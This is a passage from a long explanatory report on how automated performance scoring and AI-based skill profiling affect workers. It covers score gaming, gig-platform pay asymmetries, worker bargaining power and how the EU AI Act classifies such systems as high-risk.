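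Besides disclosure, workers need a workable way to appeal. IPS Journal's *Transparency is great but have you tried real accountability* compares disclosure to a notice on a locked door when workers have no practical right to challenge the result. Shipt told Sandra C. exactly what it thought she had done wrong, and she had screenshots to disprove it, but she took the course because appealing looked like more trouble.

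## How do workers game automated scores, and who pays for it?

Workers who learn what raises their score can do better work or game the score. Nearly all the evidence on gaming concerns simple counts, ratings and prices, so applying it to AI agents requires inference.

### Gaming, cheating and ordinary adaptation

Suppose Joan starts adding a short note to the ticket whenever she helps Tom by phone. This raises her level, but it also makes her profile more accurate, so she hasn't gamed anything. Every appraisal encourages this kind of adaptation, and employers usually want it.

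Tom is gaming the score if he splits one repair into several tickets, even if no rule forbids it, because his count goes up and the customer gets nothing extra. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage. Tom is cheating if he marks faults as fixed when he hasn't touched them, because the record is false.

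Workers may do any of these things to protect themselves. A worker who expects the software to underrate her may change what she does just to avoid a bad mark. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (2020) describes this kind of "anticipatory compliance" among freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. An employer that treats all of this as fraud will punish people for adjusting to a score it chose.

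### Why rewarding part of a job draws effort from the rest

Paying teachers based on their pupils' test results might make them work harder, but it might also make them neglect what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this dispute to introduce a general model of jobs with several tasks. In the main version, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks, so when one task is rewarded more, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others.

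Suppose Joan works ten hours a day, and her output equals the hours she spends closing tickets, which the software tracks, times the hours she spends helping colleagues, which it doesn't. If she spends five hours on each, her output is 25. If a bonus for closing tickets leads her to spend eight hours on tickets and two on colleagues, her output falls to 16. The software records a 60% improvement, but the company has lost 36% of her output.

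Multiplying the hours builds in the assumption that neither kind of work is useful without the other. If her output were the sum of the hours instead, it would be 10 either way, and the shift would do no harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when a job's unmeasured task is essential, the best contract that combines a fixed wage with a payment tied to the measured task sets that payment to zero. Any positive payment makes an hour of measured work worth more to the worker than an hour of unmeasured work, so a purely self-interested worker does only measured work. With only a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

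This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Many also help colleagues because they like them, so a real bonus is unlikely to reduce unseen work to zero. Rewarding the measured task does less damage when it makes the unmeasured task easier, as when difficult tickets teach Joan things she can pass on.

An employer who wants to keep the bonus can measure the neglected work better or divide the tasks differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. Joan's company could pay Tom partly per ticket and give Joan a fixed salary to train people.

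### Who can reach the passing score?

Research on strategic classification studies what happens when people know the rule used to judge them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children according to the number of books in their homes, because this number predicts success. Parents who learn the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose a company pays a £500 bonus to everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100, and a score of 60 correctly separates competent workers from the rest. Workers can raise their scores without improving their work, but each extra point takes time and trouble they value at £50. Anyone within ten points of 60 will find this worthwhile, so workers who would otherwise score only 50 now get the bonus.

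The company can respond by raising the bar to 70. Workers with a natural score of 60 or more will make up the difference and those below 60 will not, so the company again rewards the right people. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an employer who knows the costs can get close to the best achievable accuracy this way.

That accuracy burdens competent workers. Somebody with a natural score of 60 now has to put in £500 worth of effort to get a £500 bonus. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost that qualified people must bear the "social burden". They prove that this burden always rises when an institution raises its bar to become more accurate despite gaming.

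The costs can also differ between workers. Joan gives much of her help by phone, so she has to write it up before it counts. A part-timer has fewer hours to do this, and someone working in a second language may need longer. Suppose each point costs these workers £100, so they can gain at most five points.

| Bar | Natural score needed by well-placed workers | Natural score needed by badly placed workers | Mistakes |
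|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Some well-placed workers pass without being competent |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Both kinds |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Some competent but badly placed workers fail |

No single cutoff score is right for both groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that whenever one group finds it harder to game the score, even the employer's best rule wrongly rejects some of that group's members and wrongly accepts some members of the other group.

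Helping the disadvantaged group can even backfire. Suppose the company starts with a bar of 65, then pays for writing support that cuts the badly placed workers' cost to £50 a point. It can now raise the bar to 70 and judge everyone correctly. But a badly placed worker with a natural score of 64, who used to spend £100 to pass, must now spend £300. No worker in either group is better off, and some are worse off, so only the employer gains. Hu and colleagues found that subsidies can have this effect, but don't always.

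*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that these models assume workers know the scoring rule perfectly. Real workers may put effort into changes that don't improve their score, like the freelancers in Rahman's study who tried to work out the hidden score.

Workers may instead improve their work. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds this choice to the model and finds that the overall pattern of responses depends on how much gaming and improvement demand of workers and how well each works. Moving the passing score changes which workers respond, but not the overall pattern. This suggests that effective, undemanding training could reduce gaming more than a higher passing score would.

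### Drivers and freelancers

Uber raises its prices when an area has too few drivers for its customers. Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. According to the University of Warwick, which published their findings in 2017, some drivers arranged to log off together until the price rose. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. Others ignored requests for shared rides, which they disliked. The researchers linked this resistance to drivers' lack of autonomy, to pay rules they couldn't understand and to a company they could reach only by email.

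Forum posts can show that drivers made such plans, but not how often the plans worked. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) analyses price data from 137 routes in 59 urban areas for signs of coordinated log-offs. It starts with evening price spikes at Reagan National Airport near Washington, where reporters had already documented coordinated log-offs and passenger numbers did not explain the spikes. It finds similar patterns in cities including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, which makes log-offs a plausible cause there but does not prove it.

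Schröder and colleagues also explain when such a plan can work. If customers are scarce, a driver who stays online while the others log off is sure of a fare, so everyone is tempted to stay online. If there are almost enough customers for everyone, all the drivers can gain by logging off briefly, and passengers then pay higher fares. The drivers were gaming a price rather than a score of their skills, but they were also responding to software that managed them.

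Ratings can become less informative even when workers don't cheat. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) studied an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply. They attribute at least 35% to 45% of the rise to raters lowering their standards, and some of the rest to raters being more satisfied. Raters were candid when their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. When scores are inflated, a good worker finds it harder to stand out, and a single honest but lukewarm review does more damage.

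### Office workers who inflated their AI use

In 2026, rankings of employees by AI use appeared at several technology companies. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, and a short prompt uses about 30. People can't have typed most of that, so automated work by AI agents probably accounts for much of it. The total doesn't show how much of the work was useful.

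The evidence of gaming is clearer at Amazon. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees said colleagues were having AI agents do unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching them anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

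An engineer at Microsoft gave a similar reason to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The engineer inflated the numbers to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to reach the top of a ranking. The employer still pays for the wasted tokens. Enjoyment was another motive. An Amazon employee quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* called maximising the count "the most fun I've had at work".

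Amazon closed the ranking on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The company says employees built it as an experiment, that it was never an official tool, and that Amazon monitors token use only to understand costs and efficiency. If so, a score can change workers' behaviour even when the employer offers no formal reward for it.

High AI use can also be a sign of good work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. But once people use tokens just to raise their count, the count no longer distinguishes that engineer from someone wasting tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending. Fortune linked this to the same trend,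 though useful work may account for much of the bill.

These reports rely on a few employees, so they can't show how common the behaviour was. The rankings were also simple counters. AI agents helped people game them but did not assess anyone.

### When AI help hides ability

AI can make output a poor guide to ability even if nobody wastes a token. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model workers who compete for prizes such as a promotion. Each worker divides effort between creative work, which needs judgement and expertise, and routine work, which follows known rules. The employer sees only the resulting performance:

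average performance = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b, γ)

Here *a* is creative effort, *θ* is the worker's ability, *b* is routine effort and *γ* is the capability of AI. The model's two central assumptions are that ability makes only creative effort more productive and that better AI makes only routine effort more productive.

In a simplified example, two people each work five hours and choose whichever kind of work gets them more points. The more able worker gets 6 points for an hour of creative work, and the less able one gets 3.

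| Points from an hour of routine work | More able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (weak AI) | 30, by creative work | 15, by creative work |
| 4 (better AI) | 30, by creative work | 20, by routine work |
| 8 (very capable AI) | 40, by routine work | 40, by routine work |

With very capable AI, both workers produce the same amount in the same way, so an employer can't tell from their output who is more able. An employer who only wants the output may be happy with this, but a skill profile based on it would be useless for deciding who should handle a problem that the AI can't.

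Qiu and colleagues define performance manipulation as a response to competition in which workers put in more routine effort but no more creative effort. In their model, less able workers do this but the most able do not. They propose that employers assess people on tasks that depend on judgement, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar system, and offer larger rewards to top performers. For example, among four workers, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 would encourage more creative effort than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3.

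In Qiu and colleagues' model, a bigger prize can encourage creative effort because that effort raises measured performance. Joan's phone calls don't raise her score at all, so a bigger prize would give her another reason to stop answering the phone. This difference explains why the advice on rewards seems to contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom, who recommend weak incentives when important work is hard to measure.

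Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. A language model identified the techniques in each program and classified each technique as creative or routine. Expert contestants used an average of 1.87 creative techniques, while others used 0.85. Within the same contest, experts still used more creative techniques but not significantly more routine ones.

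The contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they support the model's account of how ability shows when AI is weak. The collapse under very capable AI remains a prediction. The remedy also depends on AI remaining much worse at creative work than at routine work. If AI gets good enough at both, even a task that requires a lot of judgement may fail to distinguish between workers who use AI.

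### Secrecy and closer monitoring

An employer who discovers gaming may hide the scoring rule, as the platform in Rahman's study did. Hardt and colleagues accept that some scores may work only if they stay secret, but warn that secrecy is not a robust solution. Rules leak, and people can often work them out from the results. For example, Joan's colleagues will notice if everyone who writes long ticket notes gets a good score.

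The employer may then collect more data to catch the people who have worked out the rule. Suppose Joan's company starts recording how long each employee is active in each program to detect padded tickets. Employees who never padded a ticket now face closer monitoring too. Some may keep programs open to avoid looking idle, and the employer may take this as proof that it needs to monitor them even more closely.

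Each step makes sense for the person taking it, but honest workers end up with less privacy and a rule they can't see. None of the studies above followed a workplace through the whole cycle, so the later stages are a plausible inference from the evidence. Employers can avoid the cycle by removing the incentive for gaming, as Amazon did when it responded to the gaming by dropping its ranking.

### Is an agent that reads the work harder to game?

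An employer might hope to escape the cycle by replacing counts with an AI agent that reads the work itself. The agent could detect that Tom's five tickets describe one repair, or that an employee's AI sessions produced nothing anyone used. To fool it, Tom would need tickets, messages and program code that all fit together. In strategic classification terms, each extra point would take more effort to gain than it does when the score is a count.

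But AI also makes convincing text easy to produce. Tom could have a model turn a simple repair into an impressive account of careful diagnosis. Language models also tend to favour AI-written text, which could give him a further advantage. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) considers people who ask a language model how to respond to an automated decision. Employees who can use the same model as their employer could get particularly good advice about what it rewards.

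An agent may also struggle to recognise the judgement that employers most want to reward. When Qiu and colleagues had a stronger model check the techniques that a smaller model had labelled creative, it agreed with only 63.2% of the labels. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But if models disagree about what counts as creative, an employee could make routine work look original.

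Joan would also still have a reason to neglect the phone, unless her employer let the agent record her calls as well.

None of these studies directly compared how easily workers can game an agent and a simple count. An employer could test this by asking volunteers to raise their scores under each system without improving their work, then having experts mark the work without seeing the scores. The system whose scores rose more without a matching rise in the experts' marks would be easier to game. The employer would also need to check which workers raised their scores, since an agent that rewards polished writing could be easier for strong writers to game.

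## Who gains power when employers hold the profiles?

Suppose Joan asks for a pay rise. Her manager can look up how many tickets she closes, which skills her profile lists and how she compares with her colleagues. Joan knows her own work and salary, but she can't see her colleagues' profiles and may not be able to see her own.

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one side of a bargain knows more than the other about what is at stake. Employers have long had some advantage because they know what everyone earns. Workers had an advantage too, because only they knew how hard the work was, how fast they could go and how little pay they would accept. With continuous assessment, employers can learn much of this without telling workers anything in return.

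### What Uber drivers could not see

Rosenblat and Stark (2016) gave an early, detailed account of this imbalance in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. Over nine months they collected about 1,350 items, largely from online forums for Uber drivers, and interviewed seven drivers.

An Uber driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request and couldn't see the destination or fare before accepting. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, from which Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest. That left the driver at most $3.20, before paying for fuel. Uber expected drivers to accept most requests, often 80% or 90%, and those who cancelled unprofitable trips risked deactivation. It also guaranteed some drivers a minimum hourly income without disclosing how it chose them.

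Disputes were just as uneven. Uber halved one driver's pay for a trip after the passenger complained about an inefficient route. The driver had a dashcam video of the passenger giving him directions at every turn, and Uber restored the money. Without his own recording, he would have had only Uber's data.

Forum users may have more complaints than other drivers, so the study can't show how most drivers felt. But all drivers used the same app, so the study's findings about what they could see don't depend on a representative sample.

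Uber has since narrowed the gap. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) states that drivers in most US cities see the pay, pickup and drop-off before they decide, can refuse any offer without penalty, and can use competing apps. They still can't see what Uber offers other drivers for the same trip.

### Setting pay for each person

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms use this advantage to pay people differently for the same work, based on data about each of them. The paper draws on fieldwork with drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

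A simple example shows why a company might do this. Suppose a platform has three similar trips to fill and takes in $18 for each before paying the driver. It has three drivers, each with a different minimum they would accept. If it has to offer them all the same pay, it earns the most by offering $12.

| | Lowest pay the driver would accept | Same pay for everyone | Individual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
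| Driver A | $8 | $12 | $8 |
| Driver B | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Driver C | $16 | No trip | $16 |
| Platform's profit | | $12 | $18 |

With individual pay, driver A loses $4, but driver C gets work and another passenger gets a ride. The average payment is $12 either way, so someone who checked only the average would miss driver A's loss.

Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, studied a change in how Uber sets pay, using data from 647 US drivers and 1.9 million trips. In 2022 Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with pay set by an algorithm in some states, and Kala compared these with states that kept the old system. Drivers' base pay fell by between $0.69 and $1.27 a trip, depending on the estimation method. A driver whose rejection rate for trip offers was ten percentage points lower than another's lost about $14 more a month. This is what one would expect if Uber had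 learned who would work for less.

Kala labels the draft preliminary and was still revising it in April 2026, and its evidence is inconclusive. In its main model, neither the pay cut nor its link with rejection rates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Uber also began showing drivers the pay and destination in advance, so picky drivers could have earned more by choosing better trips, even if Uber offered everyone the same pay. Kala couldn't see the offers drivers rejected, which would have helped separate these explanations.

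Some effects were positive. Fares fell by $2.88 a trip, and drivers waited 1.68 minutes less between trips. At the average values in Kala's sample, a driver who earned $1 less per trip but had this shorter wait would make about $28.60 an hour instead of $28.90.

British evidence is less favourable to Uber. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, used trip records that drivers had requested from the company. The study covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025). After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, while drivers' hourly income fell from over £22 to just over £19, after inflation but before operating costs. Uber's typical share of the fare rose, and its share reached 50% on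 some trips. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of drivers, and Uber's larger share doesn't prove that it set pay separately for each driver.

Drivers have tried to test whether Uber and Lyft make different offers to different drivers. WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and got slightly different offers for nearly identical jobs. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* describes similar tests on Uber and Lyft. The tests show that offers can differ, but they don't identify the cause, which could be a personal profile, a bonus or a random experiment.

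Uber denies personalising drivers' fares. It told Michigan Public (2023) that it does not consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or previous trips. Lyft called Dubal's paper "biased". In its 2026 report, Uber promises not to use personal data to set individual prices for customers, but the report doesn't include the same promise about drivers' pay. When algorithmic pay began, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022) that he had no evidence of Uber paying people according to what they would accept, but objected that the company's secrecy made this impossible to check.

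There is moderate evidence that algorithmic pay has reduced some drivers' earnings, but only weak evidence that platforms deliberately pay less to people who will accept less. The practice may extend beyond driving. Novara Media's *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage* cites a Roosevelt Institute report on apps that pay US nurses different amounts for the same work in the same facility.

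All of this concerns pricing software for gig workers, not AI agents that read office work. Joan's salary probably changes once a year, not with every ticket. But an agent with access to her profile could suggest the smallest rise likely to keep her from leaving, and she would have no way to know.

### Profiles that stay behind

Joan could change jobs if she got a poor offer, but her profile would stay with her old employer. Suppose she is worth £50,000 a year to any payroll software company, but the other companies see only her CV and would offer £42,000. Her employer can keep her by paying slightly more than £42,000. If she could prove to the others how good she is, they might offer closer to £50,000.

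Amanda Pallais tested the value of such proof in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014). She hired 952 randomly chosen workers through an online marketplace and gave some of them more detailed public evaluations than others. Being hired and getting a detailed evaluation each improved workers' later job prospects.

Schwartz argues on the labour law blog OnLabor that ordinary workers often don't know what performance data their employers hold and can't get it, so they can't use it to impress a new employer. This is plausible, but Schwartz gives no figures. Pallais provides good evidence that public evaluations can help freelancers, but applying that result to skill profiles is an inference.

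A portable profile could also harm workers. A new employer might believe Joan's incorrect level of 2.0. If most applicants showed their profiles, employers might assume that anyone who refused had something to hide. Joan would benefit most if she could correct her profile and then decide who sees it.

### Finding or discouraging organisers

Workers who can't bargain well alone can organise, but an employer with detailed profiles may be able to predict when they will. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain, was scoring its stores on how likely their staff were to unionise. The scores combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. Whole Foods scored only whole stores, but an AI agent that reads messages could make the same kind of estimate about individual employees.

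Schwartz claims that employers have already used AI tools to profile and suppress potential organisers, but provides no data. Aloisi and De Stefano warn more cautiously that automated assessments give employers new opportunities to deter union activity.

Individual scores could also discourage organising, even if no one is trying to identify organisers. If two coworkers each get a private score and a different bonus, they may see each other as competitors and never discover that they share a complaint.

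*Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, a case study of a food-delivery company in Germany, found an information asymmetry between the company and its couriers, but no evidence that the company profiled individual couriers to discipline them.

Workers can sometimes use data to their own advantage. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that lets US drivers pool their pay records for labour organisers. The pooled records showed that Uber kept an average of 30% of what passengers paid, a figure no single driver could have calculated. Organisers used such figures to campaign for a bill.

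The evidence that employers gain power this way is weaker than the evidence on pay. The Whole Foods case shows that a large employer wanted to predict organising, but none of these sources measures how often employers do this or whether it prevents unions from forming.

### Recording what experts know

Joan's rare knowledge of the 2015 payroll software helps her in a pay negotiation, because her employer would struggle without her. If an AI agent writes a guide from her old tickets, Tom or an outside contractor can do the same repairs. The company has good reasons to want the guide, since Joan might fall ill or retire. She might welcome fewer phone calls, but she would lose some bargaining power and probably get nothing for the guide.

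*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, shows that software can pass on expertise in this way. They studied about 5,000 customer support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant had learned which answers led to good results and suggested them to everyone. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, with new and less skilled workers gaining most. The best workers gained little, even though their conversations had helped to train the assistant.

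The new workers clearly benefited from the software. The study raises the question of whether a company should pay its best workers for the examples they provide, because the software makes those workers less exceptional.

Workers can lose power even when managers don't intend it. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) examines an algorithmic management system whose managers did not set out to create a surveillance regime. The system still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power.

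There is good evidence that AI can spread expertise, but the evidence here that workers lose power as a result comes only from case studies. Neither study shows that a company used recorded expertise to move jobs elsewhere or replace the people who supplied it. It is reasonable to fear that companies will do this, and more capable agents make it easier.

### Copies of managers

Managers' expertise can be recorded too. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked people about "manager clone agents", AI systems trained on a manager's messages and decisions to act on that manager's behalf. A clone might attend a meeting, approve expenses or answer a worker's questions.

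The researchers held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers from industries such as technology, media and healthcare. Participants recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, then wrote short stories about what a clone would have done. They acted out their reactions to each other's stories and discussed what a clone should be allowed to do. The findings therefore describe what participants expect and fear, since the study did not observe any workplace that used a clone.

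Many participants hoped a clone would save time and make managers easier to reach. One worker imagined it greeting him on Monday with a ranked list of tasks and contacting the real manager when it couldn't answer a question. Others thought people might tell a clone things they wouldn't dare say to their boss.

Several hopes had a matching fear. Workers worried about losing the weekly updates and casual chats that help them make a good impression and get promoted. Some said they would feel unimportant if their manager sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting. Managers worried about being blamed for what their clone said, and workers about being blamed for following its advice. One manager asked what purpose his job would serve if an agent could do it.

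Status affected what people were willing to delegate to a clone. A company vice president considered introductory sessions for new employees repetitive and entirely replaceable, but a worker with one to two years' experience wanted a real person at that stage. Participants suggested giving workers a protected right to ask for a human, since managers usually decide when to send the clone.

The workshops are weak evidence of how common these views are, because the 23 participants were mostly in their twenties and early thirties and the researchers encouraged them to imagine technology beyond what exists today. But the stories point to a problem that an employer could check for in a trial. If workers confide in a clone and its records are used in their profiles, the employer learns things the workers would never have told a manager.

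### How profiles could help workers

A line manager and the company can want different things. Joan's manager may prefer to keep her on payroll faults because she is good at fixing them. In *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, Ingrid Haegele (2022) found evidence of this at a large manufacturing firm. When managers temporarily had less reason to hold on to their staff, workers' applications for promotion rose by 123%. If other departments can search Joan's profile, they could find her even if her manager never mentions her.

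Profiles might also reduce favouritism. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotions Gap*, Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women got better ratings than men for performance but worse ratings for potential, which accounted for up to half of the gender gap in promotions. The women went on to outperform men with the same potential ratings. A record of what people have done could give a passed-over employee evidence to challenge a manager's judgment of their potential.

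These studies show that managers can block or misjudge good people, but not that software does better. A profile that leaves out Joan's phone calls would be unfair in a different way.

There is less direct evidence on profiles. Researchers linked Johnson & Johnson's skills programme to more internal moves, but that doesn't show that the profiles caused them. In the OECD employer survey, managers often said that algorithmic management improves their decisions, but their opinion doesn't show whether the right people got promoted.

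Joan gains the most from a profile if she can see it, correct it and use it to apply for other jobs. Johnson & Johnson offered its employees much of this. The same software would be far less useful to her if only her manager could see her profile.

### Does consulting workers help?

Workers can regain some of this power by helping decide how a system works before the employer introduces it. Anna Milanez tested this for the OECD in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms.

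In an experiment, workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to the system's settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to use, and agreed on one they believed would keep the firm's productivity gains while improving workers' jobs.

A system might dictate the order of every task or let workers choose the order within a batch. If output is about the same either way, letting workers choose gives them some freedom without hurting the firm. A manager deciding alone might never discover this, because workers know more about which instructions make the job harder.

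Aloisi and De Stefano slightly overstate the experiment's result when they cite it as finding that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. The system was a simulation, and the finding rests on participants' predictions of the design's effects, not on months of output and well-being in a working factory. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other industries and countries. German works councils also have legal rights that give managers a reason to reach agreement, so the result may not hold in workplaces where managers can ignore what workers tell them.

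Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. OECD's *AI and work* describes surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, in which consultation was associated with better outcomes, but this may be because good employers are more likely to consult workers. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents Deutsche Telekom as a case where collective bargaining supported a better use of AI, but this evidence is again from Germany.

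Employers may also say they consult workers while leaving out the people the software assesses. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, 63% of firms in the OECD employer survey said they consult workers, but they mainly consulted managers. In the UK call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt the AI, and gave them little say over its use in pay or discipline. By then, the representatives could ask for changes to the system but could no longer help choose it.

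## What does the EU AI Act require of employers who use these systems?

The EU AI Act will require employers to tell worker representatives about a system before it starts running, when the representatives have more influence. It will also place duties on the companies that build the software. Lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current text with the changes marked.

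The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer in Dublin buys profiling software from an American company, the American company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, and the Act covers both.

### Which uses are high-risk?

The Act allows most workplace AI but attaches duties to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. Point 4 of that list covers employment. It includes AI systems intended for:

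- recruiting or selecting people, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination
- allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explains how to apply the list. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Employment Spotlight*, regards them as the best indication so far of how regulators are likely to classify systems.

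The European Commission reads the employment category broadly. Monitoring workers is enough to make a system high-risk, even if the results don't affect their pay or hours. Performance includes the quality of work as well as its speed, so an AI agent's written judgement of Joan would count. The category also covers decisions that a manager formally makes but bases largely on the software's output.

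The high-risk category also covers freelancers and platform workers. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, includes a ride-hailing platform that lowers the pay of drivers with poor ratings and a law firm that assigns work using a score based partly on how quickly its lawyers answer email. But a system that assigns jobs according to who holds a forklift permit is not high-risk, because a permit is an objective requirement of the job.

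Minor everyday decisions, such as who sits at which desk, also fall outside the category. So do systems that an employer uses only to ensure safety, protect property or meet a legal duty. An email scanner would be excluded if it only looks for attacks, but not if it also helps to assess staff.

### Why a profiling system can't be exempt

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that has no material influence on decisions. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. For example, the European Commission would exempt software that compiles attendance records for managers without judging them. It would also exempt a writing assistant that tidies a manager's finished promotion report without changing the rating.

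A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the European Commission gives inferring someone's "ability to perform a task" as an example. Software that reads Joan's tickets and rates her skill at database repairs is therefore profiling her.

Profiling removes the exemption only for systems that already have a listed purpose, so it doesn't make a system high-risk by itself. An app that predicts what each employee will want for lunch profiles people, but this doesn't make it high-risk, because planning a canteen menu is not a listed purpose.

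Having a manager approve the results doesn't change the classification either. This matters because people often go along with what the software recommends, as the experiments on AI advice found. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between agents. If one agent collects tickets, another summarises them and a third ranks the engineers, the European Commission treats them as a single system.

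### Three uses of the same profile

Joan's employer could use her skill profile in a colleague directory, a training recommender or a dismissal shortlist. The table shows how the draft guidelines apply to each use.

| Use | Does it have a listed purpose? | Could it be exempt? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague directory | Unclear, and more likely if it shows skill levels | No, because it profiles people | Unclear |
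| Training recommender | Probably not, if training is voluntary and only Joan sees the advice | It doesn't need to be | Probably not |
| Dismissal shortlist | Yes | No, because it profiles people | Yes |

The directory is the hardest to classify. If it only lists "payroll" beside Joan's name so that colleagues can find her, the provider can argue that it doesn't monitor or evaluate her performance. That argument is much weaker if managers can also see that Joan's level is 2.0 and Tom's is 3.1. The classification matters because either all the high-risk duties apply to the directory or none do.

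Joan's training recommender resembles a system that the European Commission gives as an example of one that is not high-risk, which assesses progress in voluntary courses and sends feedback only to the employee. Her recommender would use far more of her work, but the Commission also excludes software that compares a worker's sales with the company average and shows the result only to that worker. The recommender would become high-risk if it assessed Joan's results in a course and her promotion depended on them.

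The shortlist is clearly high-risk. Redundancy counts as termination, and it makes no difference that a manager signs each dismissal letter.

### When an employer changes the purpose

All three uses could rely on the same software, so the classification depends on its intended purpose. Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For People Skills, a regulator could therefore consider both Microsoft's warnings against certain uses and its promotion of the product for staffing and hiring.

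Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider. Suppose Joan's employer bought a general AI assistant to help with email, then set it up to read every engineer's tickets and choose five people to dismiss. The employer would have to test and document software it didn't build, in addition to its duties as a deployer.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original provider must share technical documents and known limitations with the employer, and give it enough access to test the system. But the provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general assistants have an obvious reason to include such a statement, which could leave an employer unable to meet its new duties.

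The law is less clear about a manager who pastes a few tickets into a chatbot and asks which engineer is weakest. A court might decide that one question doesn't change the system's intended purpose. Regulators would also be unlikely to find out.

### What providers must do

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will have to:

- identify and reduce risks for as long as the system is in use
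- train and test it on suitable data and look for bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs
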